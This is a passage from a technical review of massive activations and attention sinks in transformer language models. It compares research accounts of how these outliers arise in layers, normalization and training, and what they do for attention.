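Removing the feed-forward block of the same layer still left elevated activations in the middle layers, although they faded in deeper ones. This should not happen if one layer were the only source. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that removing only what the feed-forward block added to the beginning-of-sequence token could eliminate both the massive activations and the attention sinks. It also reports that massive activations develop in more than one stage in Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B. Owen and colleagues observed several separate increases in Falcon-2-11B, and Qwen2.5-7B has two step-up blocks in the table above. The single-layer account describes many models well, including LLaMA2-7B, but it does not hold for all of them.

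Researchers also disagree about which layer produces the massive activation in Llama-3.1-8B. Shi and colleagues place it at layer 6, and at layer 7 in the instruction-tuned version. Peng and colleagues found that the first token already has a large state with a fixed direction after two layers, and a later analysis of a DeepSeek model derived from Llama-3.1-8B also points to layer 2. Layer 2 therefore looks more likely for the Llama model. For Qwen3-8B, Shi and colleagues' result matches the step-up table.

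Shi and colleagues noticed that the first token produces massive activations again in the last two layers but did not explain why. The step-down blocks may be the reason. In Qwen3-8B, blocks 70 and 72 are the feed-forward halves of the last two layers, and their outputs are as large as the values they cancel.

### The gating channel

In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that a single dimension of the step-up block's input determines whether massive activations appear. They call this dimension the massive activation gating channel.

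Mao and colleagues first found it in LLaMA-3.2-1B, using sequences of five random tokens. In one sequence, the first token was a Czech word, and its normalized state had a value of 8.8 in one dimension and less than 2 in magnitude everywhere else. The other four tokens had values between −0.8 and 1.0 in that dimension, and only the first token produced massive activations. The researchers then fed the block vectors of random numbers. When they moved the largest number into the gating channel, the output had the familiar few enormous values. Moving it into either of two other dimensions had no such effect. When they drew the numbers from distributions with more extreme values, the largest output rose from about 40 to about 400, roughly the size of the massive activations in that model.

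Their explanation considers what happens as the value $x$ in one input dimension $i$ becomes very large while everything else stays fixed. Neuron $j$ then receives a gate input of about $g_{ji}x$, where $g_{ji}$ is the $i$-th entry of its gate row. If $x$ is positive, a neuron with a positive $g_{ji}$ opens and one with a negative $g_{ji}$ closes. The whole output approaches

$$F(h) \approx x^2 \sum_{j:\,g_{ji}>0} g_{ji}\,u_{ji}\,D_j$$

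where $D_j$ is the $j$-th column of the down matrix. The output can only have a few enormous values if this weighted sum of columns has them. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, one neuron dominates the sum so thoroughly that the output is almost a copy of a single column, multiplied by a large number. In the other five models that Mao and colleagues examined, two or three columns of very similar shape share this role.

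The six models come from four families and have between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. Three require a large positive value in the gating channel, and the other three require a strongly negative one. They differ because SiLU treats positive and negative numbers differently.

Mao and colleagues also repeated the test of SiLU that supports the quadratic derivation. If SiLU left its input unchanged at the first token, both numbers in each row would be 1:

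| Model | Cosine between SiLU's input and output | Output length divided by input length |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.23 | 0.16 |

They conclude that the assumption holds approximately for LLaMA2-7B but not for any of the others. Sun, Canziani and colleagues had presented their derivation for LLaMA2-7B and wrote that other models share the general mechanism but differ in its details. The figures for the two Qwen-based models at the bottom of the table, QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, are so low that the derivation can't apply to them as it stands.

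However, most of it holds after a small correction, which is to leave closed neurons (those with strongly negative gate inputs) out of the sum that defines $U_k$. The result is still a quadratic form. The test compares all of a block's neurons, while the massive activations depend on a few. Closed neurons ruin the comparison but contribute almost nothing to the output. This seems to be the case in Ministral-3-3B, where the cosine and the length ratio are equal, as they would be if SiLU passed some numbers unchanged and set the rest to zero.

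With this correction, the two accounts are closely related. The coefficient of $x^2$ in output dimension $k$ is the entry of $U_k$ in row $i$ and column $i$. If the trigger direction $s$ dominates the matrix, that entry is $\lambda s_i^2$, so the best candidate for a gating channel is the dimension in which $s$ has its largest component. Both accounts describe a few neurons whose output grows with the square of their input, but they differ on whether one input dimension is enough to control those neurons.

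An experiment by Mao and colleagues suggests that the first token doesn't need its original value in the gating channel to receive most of the attention, at least in LLaMA-3.2-1B. They fed the model ten ordinary sentences, replaced this value and measured how much attention the first token received in the next layer. With the original value of about 8.8, it received 89% of the attention on average. The share stayed at 89% for every replacement down to −2.5, including zero, and fell to 46% only at −7.5 and below. Other tokens have values near zero in this channel without producing massive activations, so the first token must also differ from them in other channels.

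A trigger direction with several sizeable components would behave this way. If the first token's other dimensions together contributed as much as an extra 5 in the gating channel, setting the channel to zero would reduce the total from 13.8 to 5 and the activation to $(5/13.8)^2$, or 13%, of its original size. About 50 of the original 400 would remain, still far more than an ordinary value. Only a sufficiently negative replacement would outweigh the other dimensions and close the gate. This argument is indirect because the experiment tracked attention across the whole range of replacements, but Mao and colleagues show the activations only at the extremes.

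Mao and colleagues acknowledge that a few models may need an explanation involving several channels. In QwQ-32B, they searched for the dimension that most distinguishes the first token from the second, but had to skip dimensions that already held massive activations before they found a gating channel. They haven't tested mixture-of-experts models, and they don't explain why training makes one dimension the gating channel rather than another.

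### Models with other designs

A massive activation can form without a gated feed-forward block. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, changing only the feed-forward design. The largest activation reached 3,818 in the standard gated version and 3,369 in an older design with two matrices and no gate (GeLU), and both appeared in a single step. When they replaced each feed-forward block with a single matrix or with another attention block, the largest activations were 688 and 637 and built up gradually over many layers. A sudden jump therefore seems to need a nonlinear feed-forward block, but not the multiplication that makes the Llama version quadratic.

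*Bug or Feature²* (2026) reports similar jumps in a small GPT model without gates and presents this as evidence that the mechanism is not specific to gated blocks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues had already reached the same conclusion from the experiment with GeLU.

GPT-2 can also recognize the first token by its position, because it adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces the model's attention sink to a learned bias in the queries, the way the first feed-forward block transforms the position vector, and the structure of the key matrix. Models that lack any one of these still develop sinks, so different architectures probably produce them through different circuits.

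The long plateau between the step-up and step-down blocks also depends on how often the model uses full attention. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) studies models that replace many of their full attention layers with linear attention, which takes less compute. When full attention layers are rare, the massive activations appear as isolated peaks just before each one. As full attention layers become more frequent, the values stay high between the peaks, and in a model with only full attention they form the usual plateau.

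## Attention sinks and what the outliers do for the model

Between the step-up and step-down blocks, tokens with massive activations receive much of the other tokens' attention, which makes them attention sinks. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that in LLaMA2-7B, the first token and the first full stop or newline become sinks in layer 3, one layer after their massive activations appear.

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, coined the term "attention sink" while trying to run models on very long texts. To save memory, they kept only the keys and values of the latest 1,024 tokens, and Llama-2-13B's perplexity on a book rose to 5,158. When they kept the book's first four tokens and the latest 1,020, perplexity was 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so the model needed tokens in the first positions, but their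 meaning made little difference.

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) defines a head as having a sink if the first token gets more than 30% of its attention on average. By this measure, 92% of the heads in LLaMA2-7B, 99% in LLaMA3-8B and 77% in GPT2-XL have a sink. Random tokens also produce sinks, but in the Llama models, text that repeats a single token does not. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, adds the condition that a sink must carry little information, which excludes tokens that get attention because they are informative.

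### How massive activations create a sink

The first token in LLaMA2-7B has two massive activations, with magnitudes of 2,622 and 1,547, and 4,094 other values that are mostly near 0.2. Its length is

$$\sqrt{2622^2 + 1547^2 + 4094 \times 0.2^2} \approx 3044$$

RMSNorm rescales the state to a length of √4,096 = 64, so it multiplies every value by about 0.021. The same calculation for the first full stop gives almost the same result:

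| Token | Larger value | Smaller value | Typical other value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token, before RMSNorm | 2,622 | 1,547 | 0.2 |
| First token, after RMSNorm | 55 | 32.5 | 0.004 |
| First full stop, before RMSNorm | 802 | 477 | 0.2 |
| First full stop, after RMSNorm | 55 | 33 | 0.014 |

The two tokens differ more than threefold in size before normalization but hardly differ afterwards. Sun, Canziani and colleagues confirmed this in the real model, where the states of different tokens with massive activations have cosine similarities close to 1 after the step-up block.

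A head computes its key from this normalized state. Since only two entries matter, and the second is negative, the key is approximately

$$k \approx 55\,w_1 - 32.5\,w_2$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the columns of the key matrix for the two dimensions. Both columns are fixed after training, so the key is nearly the same for every text. A head develops a sink if its queries usually point toward this key.

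Massive activations do not make the keys large, although *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes them as appearing in the key vectors. In LLaMA3-8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's keys are shorter than those of other tokens. These keys attract attention because they form a small angle with the queries.

A modest difference in score is enough for the sink to get most of the attention. Suppose that the sink scores 1 and each of 1,000 other tokens scores −7. Softmax takes exponentials, which are 2.72 for the sink and 0.91 for all the others combined, so the sink gets 75% of the attention by default. If another token matches the query and scores 3, it overrides that default, getting 85% and leaving the sink only 11%.

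Suppose we set the first token's two massive activations to zero. The remaining values have a median magnitude of about 0.2, but a few larger ones raise their root mean square, say to 0.6. The token's length then drops from 3,044 to 0.6 × 64 = 38.4. RMSNorm now multiplies the remaining values by 1.7 instead of 0.021, so they reach the next block about 80 times larger. This factor depends on the assumed 0.6, and doubling that number would halve it. The change removes the constant key and also lets the token's ordinary content into the attention block at a scale it never has during training.

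The same two values supply the key in every layer from 3 to 31. Each layer has 32 heads, so more than 900 heads depend on these two values and could all fail at once, even if the heads are redundant.

Some training runs produce attention sinks without massive activations, so the link between the two is not universal. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* reports that in models that mix full and linear attention, sink tokens less reliably have unusually large activations. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes sinks in some models that differ fundamentally from those at the beginning-of-sequence token.

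### A constant bias or a way to do nothing

In a neural network, a bias is a learned constant that a layer adds to its output whatever the input. Sun, Chen and colleagues argue that massive activations give attention a bias that the standard design lacks. They split a head's output for token $i$ into two sums:

$$\sum_{j \in C} a_{ij}v_j + \sum_{j \notin C} a_{ij}v_j$$

Here $C$ contains the tokens with massive activations. They gave LLaMA2-7B the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." and found that the first sum was nearly identical for every token and very similar across other texts. This is because, as in the normalization example, a head computes the sink's value vector from the same near-constant state as its key. They then trained a small GPT-2 with an extra learned key and value in every head. It performed as well as the standard version and had no massive activations.

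Gu and colleagues tested the key and the value separately. They trained models with about 60 million parameters, not counting embeddings, and varied what they added to each head:

| Addition to each head | Heads with a sink on the addition | Heads with a sink on the first token | Massive activations | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.2% | Yes | 3.73 |
| Learned key and value | 72.8% | 0.04% | No | 3.72 |
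| Learned key, value fixed at zero | 73.3% | 0.0% | No | 3.72 |
| Learned value only | – | 17.5% | Yes | 3.73 |

According to the bias account, the model lacks a constant added to the output. The last row supplies that constant, but the sink stays on the first token. A learned key whose value is zero replaces the sink completely, even though it adds nothing to the output. When Gu and colleagues fixed the extra value vector at a large length instead of zero, attention moved back to the first token. These models seem to have needed somewhere to put attention without much effect on the output.

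This result supports the most common explanation, that a sink lets a head do nothing even though its weights must sum to one. If a head puts a share $1-\varepsilon$ of its attention on a sink with value vector $v_s$, the length of its output is at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)\lVert v_s\rVert + \varepsilon \max_j \lVert v_j\rVert$$

which is close to zero when $\varepsilon$ and $v_s$ are both small. In LLaMA3-8B, the first token's value vectors are indeed much shorter than those of other tokens. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) attributes this to the first token's lack of meaning, but almost any word in first position produces massive activations, so the word's meaning can't be the reason. The two-entry state offers a better one. The sink's value vector is a combination of just two columns of the value matrix, so training can make it small by making those two columns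 nearly cancel.

In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the beginning-of-sequence token. The beginning-of-sequence token has the shortest value vector in the text, and the apostrophe has the longest. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) analyses a simplified version of this task, in which a model must act on a trigger and do nothing elsewhere. Any one-layer softmax model that solves it almost perfectly must put nearly all its attention on a fixed token whenever the trigger is absent. A model with ReLU attention, whose weights need not sum to one, can solve the task without a sink.

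Larger models behave as this explanation predicts. Gu and colleagues trained two models with 1 billion parameters, one with softmax attention and one with sigmoid attention, which scores each token independently. Sinks appeared in 45% of heads in the softmax model and 2.5% in the sigmoid model, which also had no massive activations. Validation loss was 3.07 with softmax and 3.10 with sigmoid. In their small models, sinks returned when they rescaled the sigmoid weights to sum to one.

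Other researchers kept softmax and gave heads an explicit way to do nothing. Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, used a method from OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which adds a learned number $b$ to the softmax of each head:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\exp(b) + \sum_{k \le i}\exp(s_{ik})}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the score of token $j$ for token $i$. The extra term takes a share of the attention but adds nothing to the output. Wang found that a mechanism controlled by the query removes the sink on the first token, while a gate that depends only on the value vectors does not. That makes sense, since whether a head has anything to retrieve depends on the query.

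Sun, Canziani and colleagues obtained a similar result in 7-billion-parameter models. When they multiplied each head's output by a gate computed from the current hidden state, the share of heads with a sink fell from 46% to 6.4%, and the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 186. Perplexity stayed at 10.1. A gate with a fixed setting for each head had little effect on the sinks, which again suggests that a gate must vary with the hidden state to replace them.

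However, a head that puts most of its attention on one token isn't always idle. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) trained a two-layer model on a task that requires sending the same information to every token. The model also developed a sink, but the sink token's value vector was as long as those of ordinary tokens. Attention maps alone can't show whether a head is idle or broadcasting information in this way.

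### Over-mixing and nearby tokens

Barbero and colleagues offer a reason why a model should want idle heads at all. Attention replaces part of each token's state with an average over other tokens, and repeated averaging makes the tokens more alike. In a simplified transformer without residual connections or nonlinear functions, the differences shrink exponentially with depth. They measure mixing by how much a small change to token $i$ at the input alters token $j$ after $L$ layers, and they prove a bound of the form

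$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \le C^L \sum_{\text{routes}} \bar a^{(L)} \cdots \bar a^{(1)}$$

Each route is a chain of tokens, one per layer, that leads from $i$ to $j$. The constant $C$ limits how much any layer can amplify a change, and each $\bar a$ is the attention weight for one step, summed over heads, plus a term for the residual stream. A sink reduces the weights between ordinary tokens. If each layer has one head that puts 80% of its attention on the sink, the routes that move between ordinary tokens in three given layers have a combined weight of at most 0.2³, or 0.008.

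They tested this in Gemma 7B by changing one word of a text, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracking how far the change spread. When they removed the beginning-of-sequence token, the change spread much more and the attention patterns became smoother. But in a 120-million-parameter model they had trained with this token always present, removing it eliminated the sink and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. The change may therefore have spread more in Gemma partly because removing the token damaged the model.

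The bound also suggests that larger models and models trained on longer texts should have stronger sinks. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that put more than 80% of their attention on the first token is 46% at 8 billion parameters, 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. But among the five model families that Gu and colleagues compared, only Pythia's sinks strengthened with size. Barbero and colleagues found almost no sinks in 120-million-parameter models trained on 128-token texts, and many more in those trained on longer texts.

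Sun, Canziani and colleagues got a different result in their 7-billion-parameter models. Extending the maximum length from 256 to 4,096 tokens raised the share of heads with a sink only from 42% to 46%. When they trained only on predictions with at least about 1,000 tokens of context, the share fell to 13%, with no change in perplexity. With at least about 2,000 tokens of context and a longer maximum length, it fell to 5.8%. If sinks existed mainly to prevent over-mixing, they should have been most useful in these long-context models.

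Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that sinks bias some heads toward nearby tokens. The next word often depends on the last few words, but attention covers the whole text, and many small weights on distant tokens add up. In the softmax example, 1,000 distant tokens would share all the attention if there were no sink or matching token, but they share 25% when there is a sink. When heads with sinks attend to anything other than the sink, they attend mostly to nearby tokens.

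This explanation has a problem too. A token late in a long text has even more distant material to ignore, so training only on such tokens should make sinks more useful, not less. One possibility is that a head with nothing to fetch can spread its attention over thousands of tokens and get a nearly constant average, whereas early in a text it has too few tokens for that. But this wouldn't explain why the 120-million-parameter models trained on 128-token texts had almost no sinks. Those models were much smaller and were trained on only 5 billion tokens, against 100 billion in the other experiment, so the two experiments may not be comparable.

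The same runs are also evidence against the idea that the purpose of massive activations is to make the model prefer nearby tokens. When the share of heads with a sink fell to 13%, the largest activation rose about tenfold, to 38,470.

### Compression in the middle layers

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, connect massive activations to another pattern, in which the hidden states of a text seem to collapse into very few directions in the middle layers. They treat the hidden states at one layer as a matrix $X$ with one row per token and calculate its entropy:

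$$H(X) = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}$$

The singular values $\sigma_j$ measure how much of the matrix lies along each of its main directions. If one direction dominates, the entropy is close to zero. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. They prove that the largest singular value satisfies

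$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other tokens align with the first. A massive activation makes $M$ enormous, so one direction must dominate.

When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the massive activations in LLaMA3-8B, the sinks also disappeared, and the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. They developed a three-phase theory from such results, in which the first fifth or so of the layers mix information between tokens, the middle layers compress it and mix little, and roughly the last 15% refine it into a prediction.

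But the theorem would hold even if the other tokens had not changed. If the first token has a length of 3,044, as in the normalization example, and every other token has a length of 38.4, the dominant direction accounts for at least 98% of the total in a text of 100 tokens. In a text of 1,000 tokens, that lower bound falls to 86%, even though the token lengths are the same. The entropy therefore mostly measures how long one row is relative to the rest, and is little evidence of whether the model has compressed the content of the text.

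Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues provide better evidence. They trained simple classifiers on the hidden states of each layer, and accuracy peaked between 25% and 75% of the way through the model, as one would expect if the middle layers held a useful summary. Next-token predictions kept improving until the end of the model. These results show that the summary and the massive activations occur at similar depths, but not that one depends on the other.

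The order of events may also be more complicated than the theory implies. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) found that the singular values shift before sinks appear, most clearly two or three layers earlier, and that editing them directly can change which sinks form later. Some change in the geometry of the hidden states is therefore part of how sinks form.

### How to tell the accounts apart

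Most of these accounts can be true together because they explain different things. The account that heads use sinks to do nothing describes a sink's effect, while preventing over-mixing and favouring nearby tokens are possible reasons why training rewards that effect. Low entropy follows from the size of the massive activations, whatever purpose the sinks serve.

The bias account and the do-nothing account differ only in how much the sink adds to a head's output, which may vary by head. One could test this by setting the sink's value vector to zero in a single head and leaving its key unchanged. Perplexity should rise if the model relied on a constant from that head and hardly change if the head was idle.

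Training models of different depths on texts of the same lengths could help separate over-mixing from a preference for nearby tokens. Over-mixing gets worse with every layer, so if it causes sinks, deeper models should have more of them, even though the amount of distant text to ignore stays the same. For compression, the simplest check is to recalculate the entropy without the tokens that have massive activations. A stronger test would be to train the same layer-by-layer classifiers on a model without massive activations, such as one with sigmoid attention, and check whether accuracy still peaks in the middle layers.

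Even if sinks are useful, the strength they reach in training may not be ideal. Shi and colleagues weakened them slightly in a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B by masking some of the dimensions that the RMSNorm before attention amplifies most. Without further training, accuracy rose from 53.8% to 54.3% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and from 86.7% to 87.5% on ARC-Challenge.

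## Why training produces outliers, and whether models need them

Massive activations arise during training rather than by design, and researchers have attributed them to word frequency, the optimizer, the normalization layers and the gradients that reach the first token. Several of these explanations can be true together, because some explain why a token's state becomes so large and others explain why the large values are concentrated in single dimensions instead of spread over all of them.

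### Frequent tokens

Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, studied the two outlier dimensions of BERT-base. The more often a token occurs in the training data, the larger its values in these dimensions tend to be, at least in some layers. To test whether frequency is the cause, they trained three smaller BERT models from the same starting weights on differently prepared text. They then measured accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, with and without each model's most damaging outlier dimension:

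| Training text | Intact | Without the outlier | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separator token after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% | 12.7 |
| Separator token every 256 tokens | 79.2% | 47.4% | 31.8 |
| Many frequent tokens replaced by rare ones | 76.8% | 74.4% | 2.4 |

The last row supports the frequency account, because a flatter distribution of tokens almost eliminated the effect. But that model was also worse to begin with, and Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the result. The second row is harder to reconcile with the account, because removing the outlier did more damage even though the text had only about a tenth as many separators, which are among the most frequent tokens. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that this model had only one important outlier and so depended on it more.

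They found no outliers in a protein model and an audio model, which they attribute to vocabularies of only 30 to 40 tokens. However, they found two outliers in a Vision Transformer, which processes patches of images and has no vocabulary.

Token frequency can't explain massive activations in models like LLaMA2-7B, where almost any token produces them in the first position. It explains last-layer outliers better, because most of those help predict common words.

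### Adam and the choice of axes

Little in a transformer's design favors one dimension over another. Rotating the residual stream and adjusting every matrix that reads from it or writes to it would leave the model's function unchanged. Even a very long state vector could therefore have a moderate value in every dimension. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, investigated why individual dimensions matter in practice. They ruled out LayerNorm and rounding errors and tentatively identified the cause as Adam, which has long been the standard optimizer for language models.

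Adam changes each weight by

$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \varepsilon}$$

where $m$ is a running average of the weight's gradient, $v$ is a running average of the squared gradient, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. Each weight therefore has its own step size.

Suppose two weights have steady gradients of 4 and 0.01. Plain gradient descent moves almost entirely along the first axis. Adam divides each gradient by its usual size, so it moves both weights equally and takes a diagonal step. If we describe the same slope with axes turned by 45 degrees, the gradients are about 2.84 and 2.82. Adam again moves equally along both axes, but this step points along the original first axis. Unlike gradient descent, Adam steps in a direction that depends on the choice of axes.

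*Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* reports that a 12-million-parameter model had no preferred dimensions when trained with stochastic gradient descent, which lacks Adam's separate step sizes. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) almost eliminated outlier activations with OrthoAdam, an optimizer that rotates the gradients onto different axes before computing Adam's averages. This is stronger evidence that the axes matter, because OrthoAdam keeps the rest of Adam unchanged.

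He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, obtained a similar result with SOAP, an optimizer that runs Adam along axes fitted to the gradients. They measured outliers by kurtosis:

$$\mathrm{Kurt} = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j s_j^4}{\big(\frac{1}{d}\sum_j s_j^2\big)^2}$$

Here $s_j$ is the root mean square of dimension $j$ over all tokens. Kurtosis is 1 if all dimensions are equally large and $d$ if only one dimension is nonzero. In a 125-million-parameter model, switching from AdamW (Adam with weight decay) to SOAP lowered the average kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1 and perplexity from 15.40 to 14.80. Lower learning rates and a larger $\varepsilon$, which makes the step sizes more alike, also reduced outliers. In a 7-billion-parameter model, however, the larger $\varepsilon$ slowed training considerably.

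Kurtosis does not distinguish outlier features from massive activations. In a text of 4,096 tokens, a single value of 2,622 gives its dimension a root mean square of 41, even if the dimension is zero at every other token.

Low kurtosis also doesn't rule out a token with an enormous state. The first token's state in LLaMA2-7B has a length of about 3,044. If that were spread evenly over the model's 4,096 dimensions, each would have a magnitude of only about 48, too small to count as a massive activation. RMSNorm would still shrink the rest of the token's content just as much. An optimizer whose updates don't depend on the coordinate axes could therefore move the point of failure from one dimension to a direction spread across many, which the usual tests would miss.

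### Normalization

He et al. found outliers whether normalization came before or after each block, and even when it had no learned weights. Kurtosis fell sharply only when they removed the standard normalization layers. Their replacement design scales down each block's output and normalizes only the queries and keys, to keep attention from collapsing onto single tokens. At 7 billion parameters, kurtosis peaked below 10, compared with more than 600 in the standard design, and the training loss was about the same.

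He and colleagues connect outliers to a known problem in deep networks, in which the states of different tokens become too similar. Let $X$ be the grid of hidden states for $n$ tokens and $d$ dimensions, rescaled so that the average squared value is one. Then

$$n^2 d\,\mathrm{Kurt}(X) + \sum_{i \ne j}(X^\top X)_{ij}^2 = \sum_{\alpha,\beta}(XX^\top)_{\alpha\beta}^2$$

The right side of the identity sums the squared dot products between tokens, so it grows when tokens become more alike. Either kurtosis or the correlations between dimensions must then grow too, but the identity doesn't determine which. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model, the layer with the highest kurtosis also had the most similar tokens. He et al. found that this link depends on the optimizer, which fits the idea that Adam directs the growth into single dimensions.

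Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested the role of normalization more directly in March 2026. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models from scratch on 100 billion tokens and changed one part of the recipe at a time:

| Change | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (normalization before each block) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich normalization | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
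| Sandwich normalization, QK variant | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |

Sandwich normalization adds a second RMSNorm to the output of each block. With 4,096 dimensions, no entry of a normalized vector can exceed 64, so a block can't add thousands to one dimension unless the learned scale is very large. The QK variant keeps the output normalization but normalizes only the queries and keys on the input side. Sun, Canziani and colleagues cite Olmo 3 for QK normalization. OLMo 2 7B, an earlier model in that family, has no massive activations, possibly because of its normalization.

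DynamicTanh replaces RMSNorm with a function that limits each entry of a token's state separately, so one huge entry no longer shrinks the others. A massive activation therefore can't turn the state into the nearly constant vector that attention sinks depend on in ordinary models.

Sinks don't appear to require massive activations, since shrinking the activations did not make sinks much rarer. With sandwich normalization, the largest activation fell by a factor of seven, but the share of heads with a sink barely changed. With DynamicTanh, it fell by a factor of 25, and sinks became more common. Removing weight decay tripled the largest activation, but sinks became rarer. Activation size and sink frequency diverged even more in the models described earlier that were trained only on predictions with long contexts.

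Sinks and massive activations are therefore separate phenomena that ordinary training happens to link. The DynamicTanh model still uses the first token as a sink but distinguishes it by other means. This is consistent with the account of LLaMA2-7B, in which two massive activations supply the sink's key. Training can produce a sink in another way when the architecture prevents massive activations.

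Other changes affect both attention sinks and outlier activations. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues reduced the queries and keys from 128 components to 8, only 4.1% of heads had a sink and the largest activation was 291. They argue that 8 components are too few to separate the sink's key from the others. The change also made the model worse at predicting text, with perplexity rising to 11.3.

### Gradients at the first token

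During training, gradients flow backward from the loss along the same connections that carry information forward. Every later token attends to the sink, so gradients from all of them accumulate there. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) found this concentration at the first token both in models they trained and in existing ones (*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*). Most of the excess arrives through the token's key and especially its value. Its query receives no gradient because the first token can attend only to itself, whatever its query is.

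A large hidden state weakens these gradients. Because RMSNorm ignores a state's length, a fixed change to a state ten times as long has only a tenth of the effect. This leads to the bound

$$\lVert g_x \rVert \le \frac{\lVert\gamma\rVert_\infty\,\lVert g_y\rVert}{\mathrm{rms}(x)}$$

where $g_y$ and $g_x$ are the gradients at the output and input of the normalization, $\lVert\gamma\rVert_\infty$ is its largest learned scale, and $\mathrm{rms}(x)$ is the root mean square of the state. The first token in LLaMA2-7B has a root mean square of about 48. If it were 0.6 without the massive activations, as in the earlier example, they would reduce the gradient about 80 times.

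Chen and colleagues tested this by weakening the gradients that pass through the values during training. This suppressed massive activations but left the sinks in place, as one would expect if the activations grow in response to those gradients.

However, McClendon and colleagues point out that the bound only gives a minimum size for the state, so it can't explain why massive activations stop growing. The sandwich model is another reason for doubt, since it had nearly as many sinks as the baseline and trained slightly better with much smaller activations. Either models can tolerate concentrated gradients, or the extra normalization controls them in some other way.

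McClendon and colleagues also removed large dimensions one at a time from a 51-million-parameter model. The gradient remained inversely proportional to the root mean square of the whole state, whichever dimension they removed. Gradient control can therefore explain why the state becomes large, but not why particular dimensions do. The Adam optimizer is the better explanation for why those dimensions become large.

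### Growth, weight decay and consolidation

In October 2026, McClendon and colleagues traced massive activations through training, using their own small models and Pythia's published checkpoints. The activations typically grow to a peak and then decline. Weight decay, which slightly shrinks the weights at every step, largely determines how high they peak.

Their explanation is a balance of two forces. Let $m$ be the size of the activation, and assume that it is proportional to the length of the weights that produce it. If the optimizer increases those weights with a strength of $c/m$, while weight decay reduces them with a strength of $\lambda m$, growth stops when

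$$\frac{c}{m} = \lambda m, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m_{\text{peak}} = \sqrt{c/\lambda}$$

Quadrupling the decay coefficient $\lambda$ should then halve the peak. When McClendon and colleagues varied $\lambda$, the peak scaled as $\lambda$ raised to a power between −0.51 and −0.57, close to the −0.5 in the formula. They chose the form $c/m$ to fit this experiment, so the agreement is not an independent test. But the same form implies that the weights initially grow with the square root of training time, and the weights did grow this way.

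The 7-billion-parameter model without weight decay fits this picture as well. Weight decay limits massive activations and doesn't cause them.

The decline after the peak remains unexplained. At the usual decay setting, the activation shrank even though the length of the relevant weights rose from 10.8 to 11.5, because the activation per unit of length fell from 4.2 to 3.2. Sun, Canziani and colleagues may have seen the same decline at a larger scale. When they doubled the training data to 200 billion tokens, the largest activation was 1,848 instead of 3,818, but two final values aren't enough to establish a peak.

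Adam also helps sustain the large dimensions. In Pythia-410m, the raw gradients on their weights are about 100 times too weak to offset weight decay. But these gradients are persistent, and Adam amplifies small, persistent gradients by dividing them by their usual size. The resulting updates are stronger than the decay.

The dimensions that end up largest emerge early in training. In Pythia-410m, the final top three had been the three largest since about step 4,000 of 143,000. Between step 16,000 and the end, their share of the sink token's squared length rose from 55% to 99% as most of the other large dimensions shrank. McClendon and colleagues could not find what determines which dimensions stay large.

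At step 16,000, the three outlier dimensions could still compensate for one another. Removing any one of them lowered attention on the sink by at most 0.015, while removing all three lowered it by 0.08. Longer training concentrates the sink token's state in fewer dimensions, so testing a half-trained model may overstate the finished model's redundancy.

### Attention without a sink

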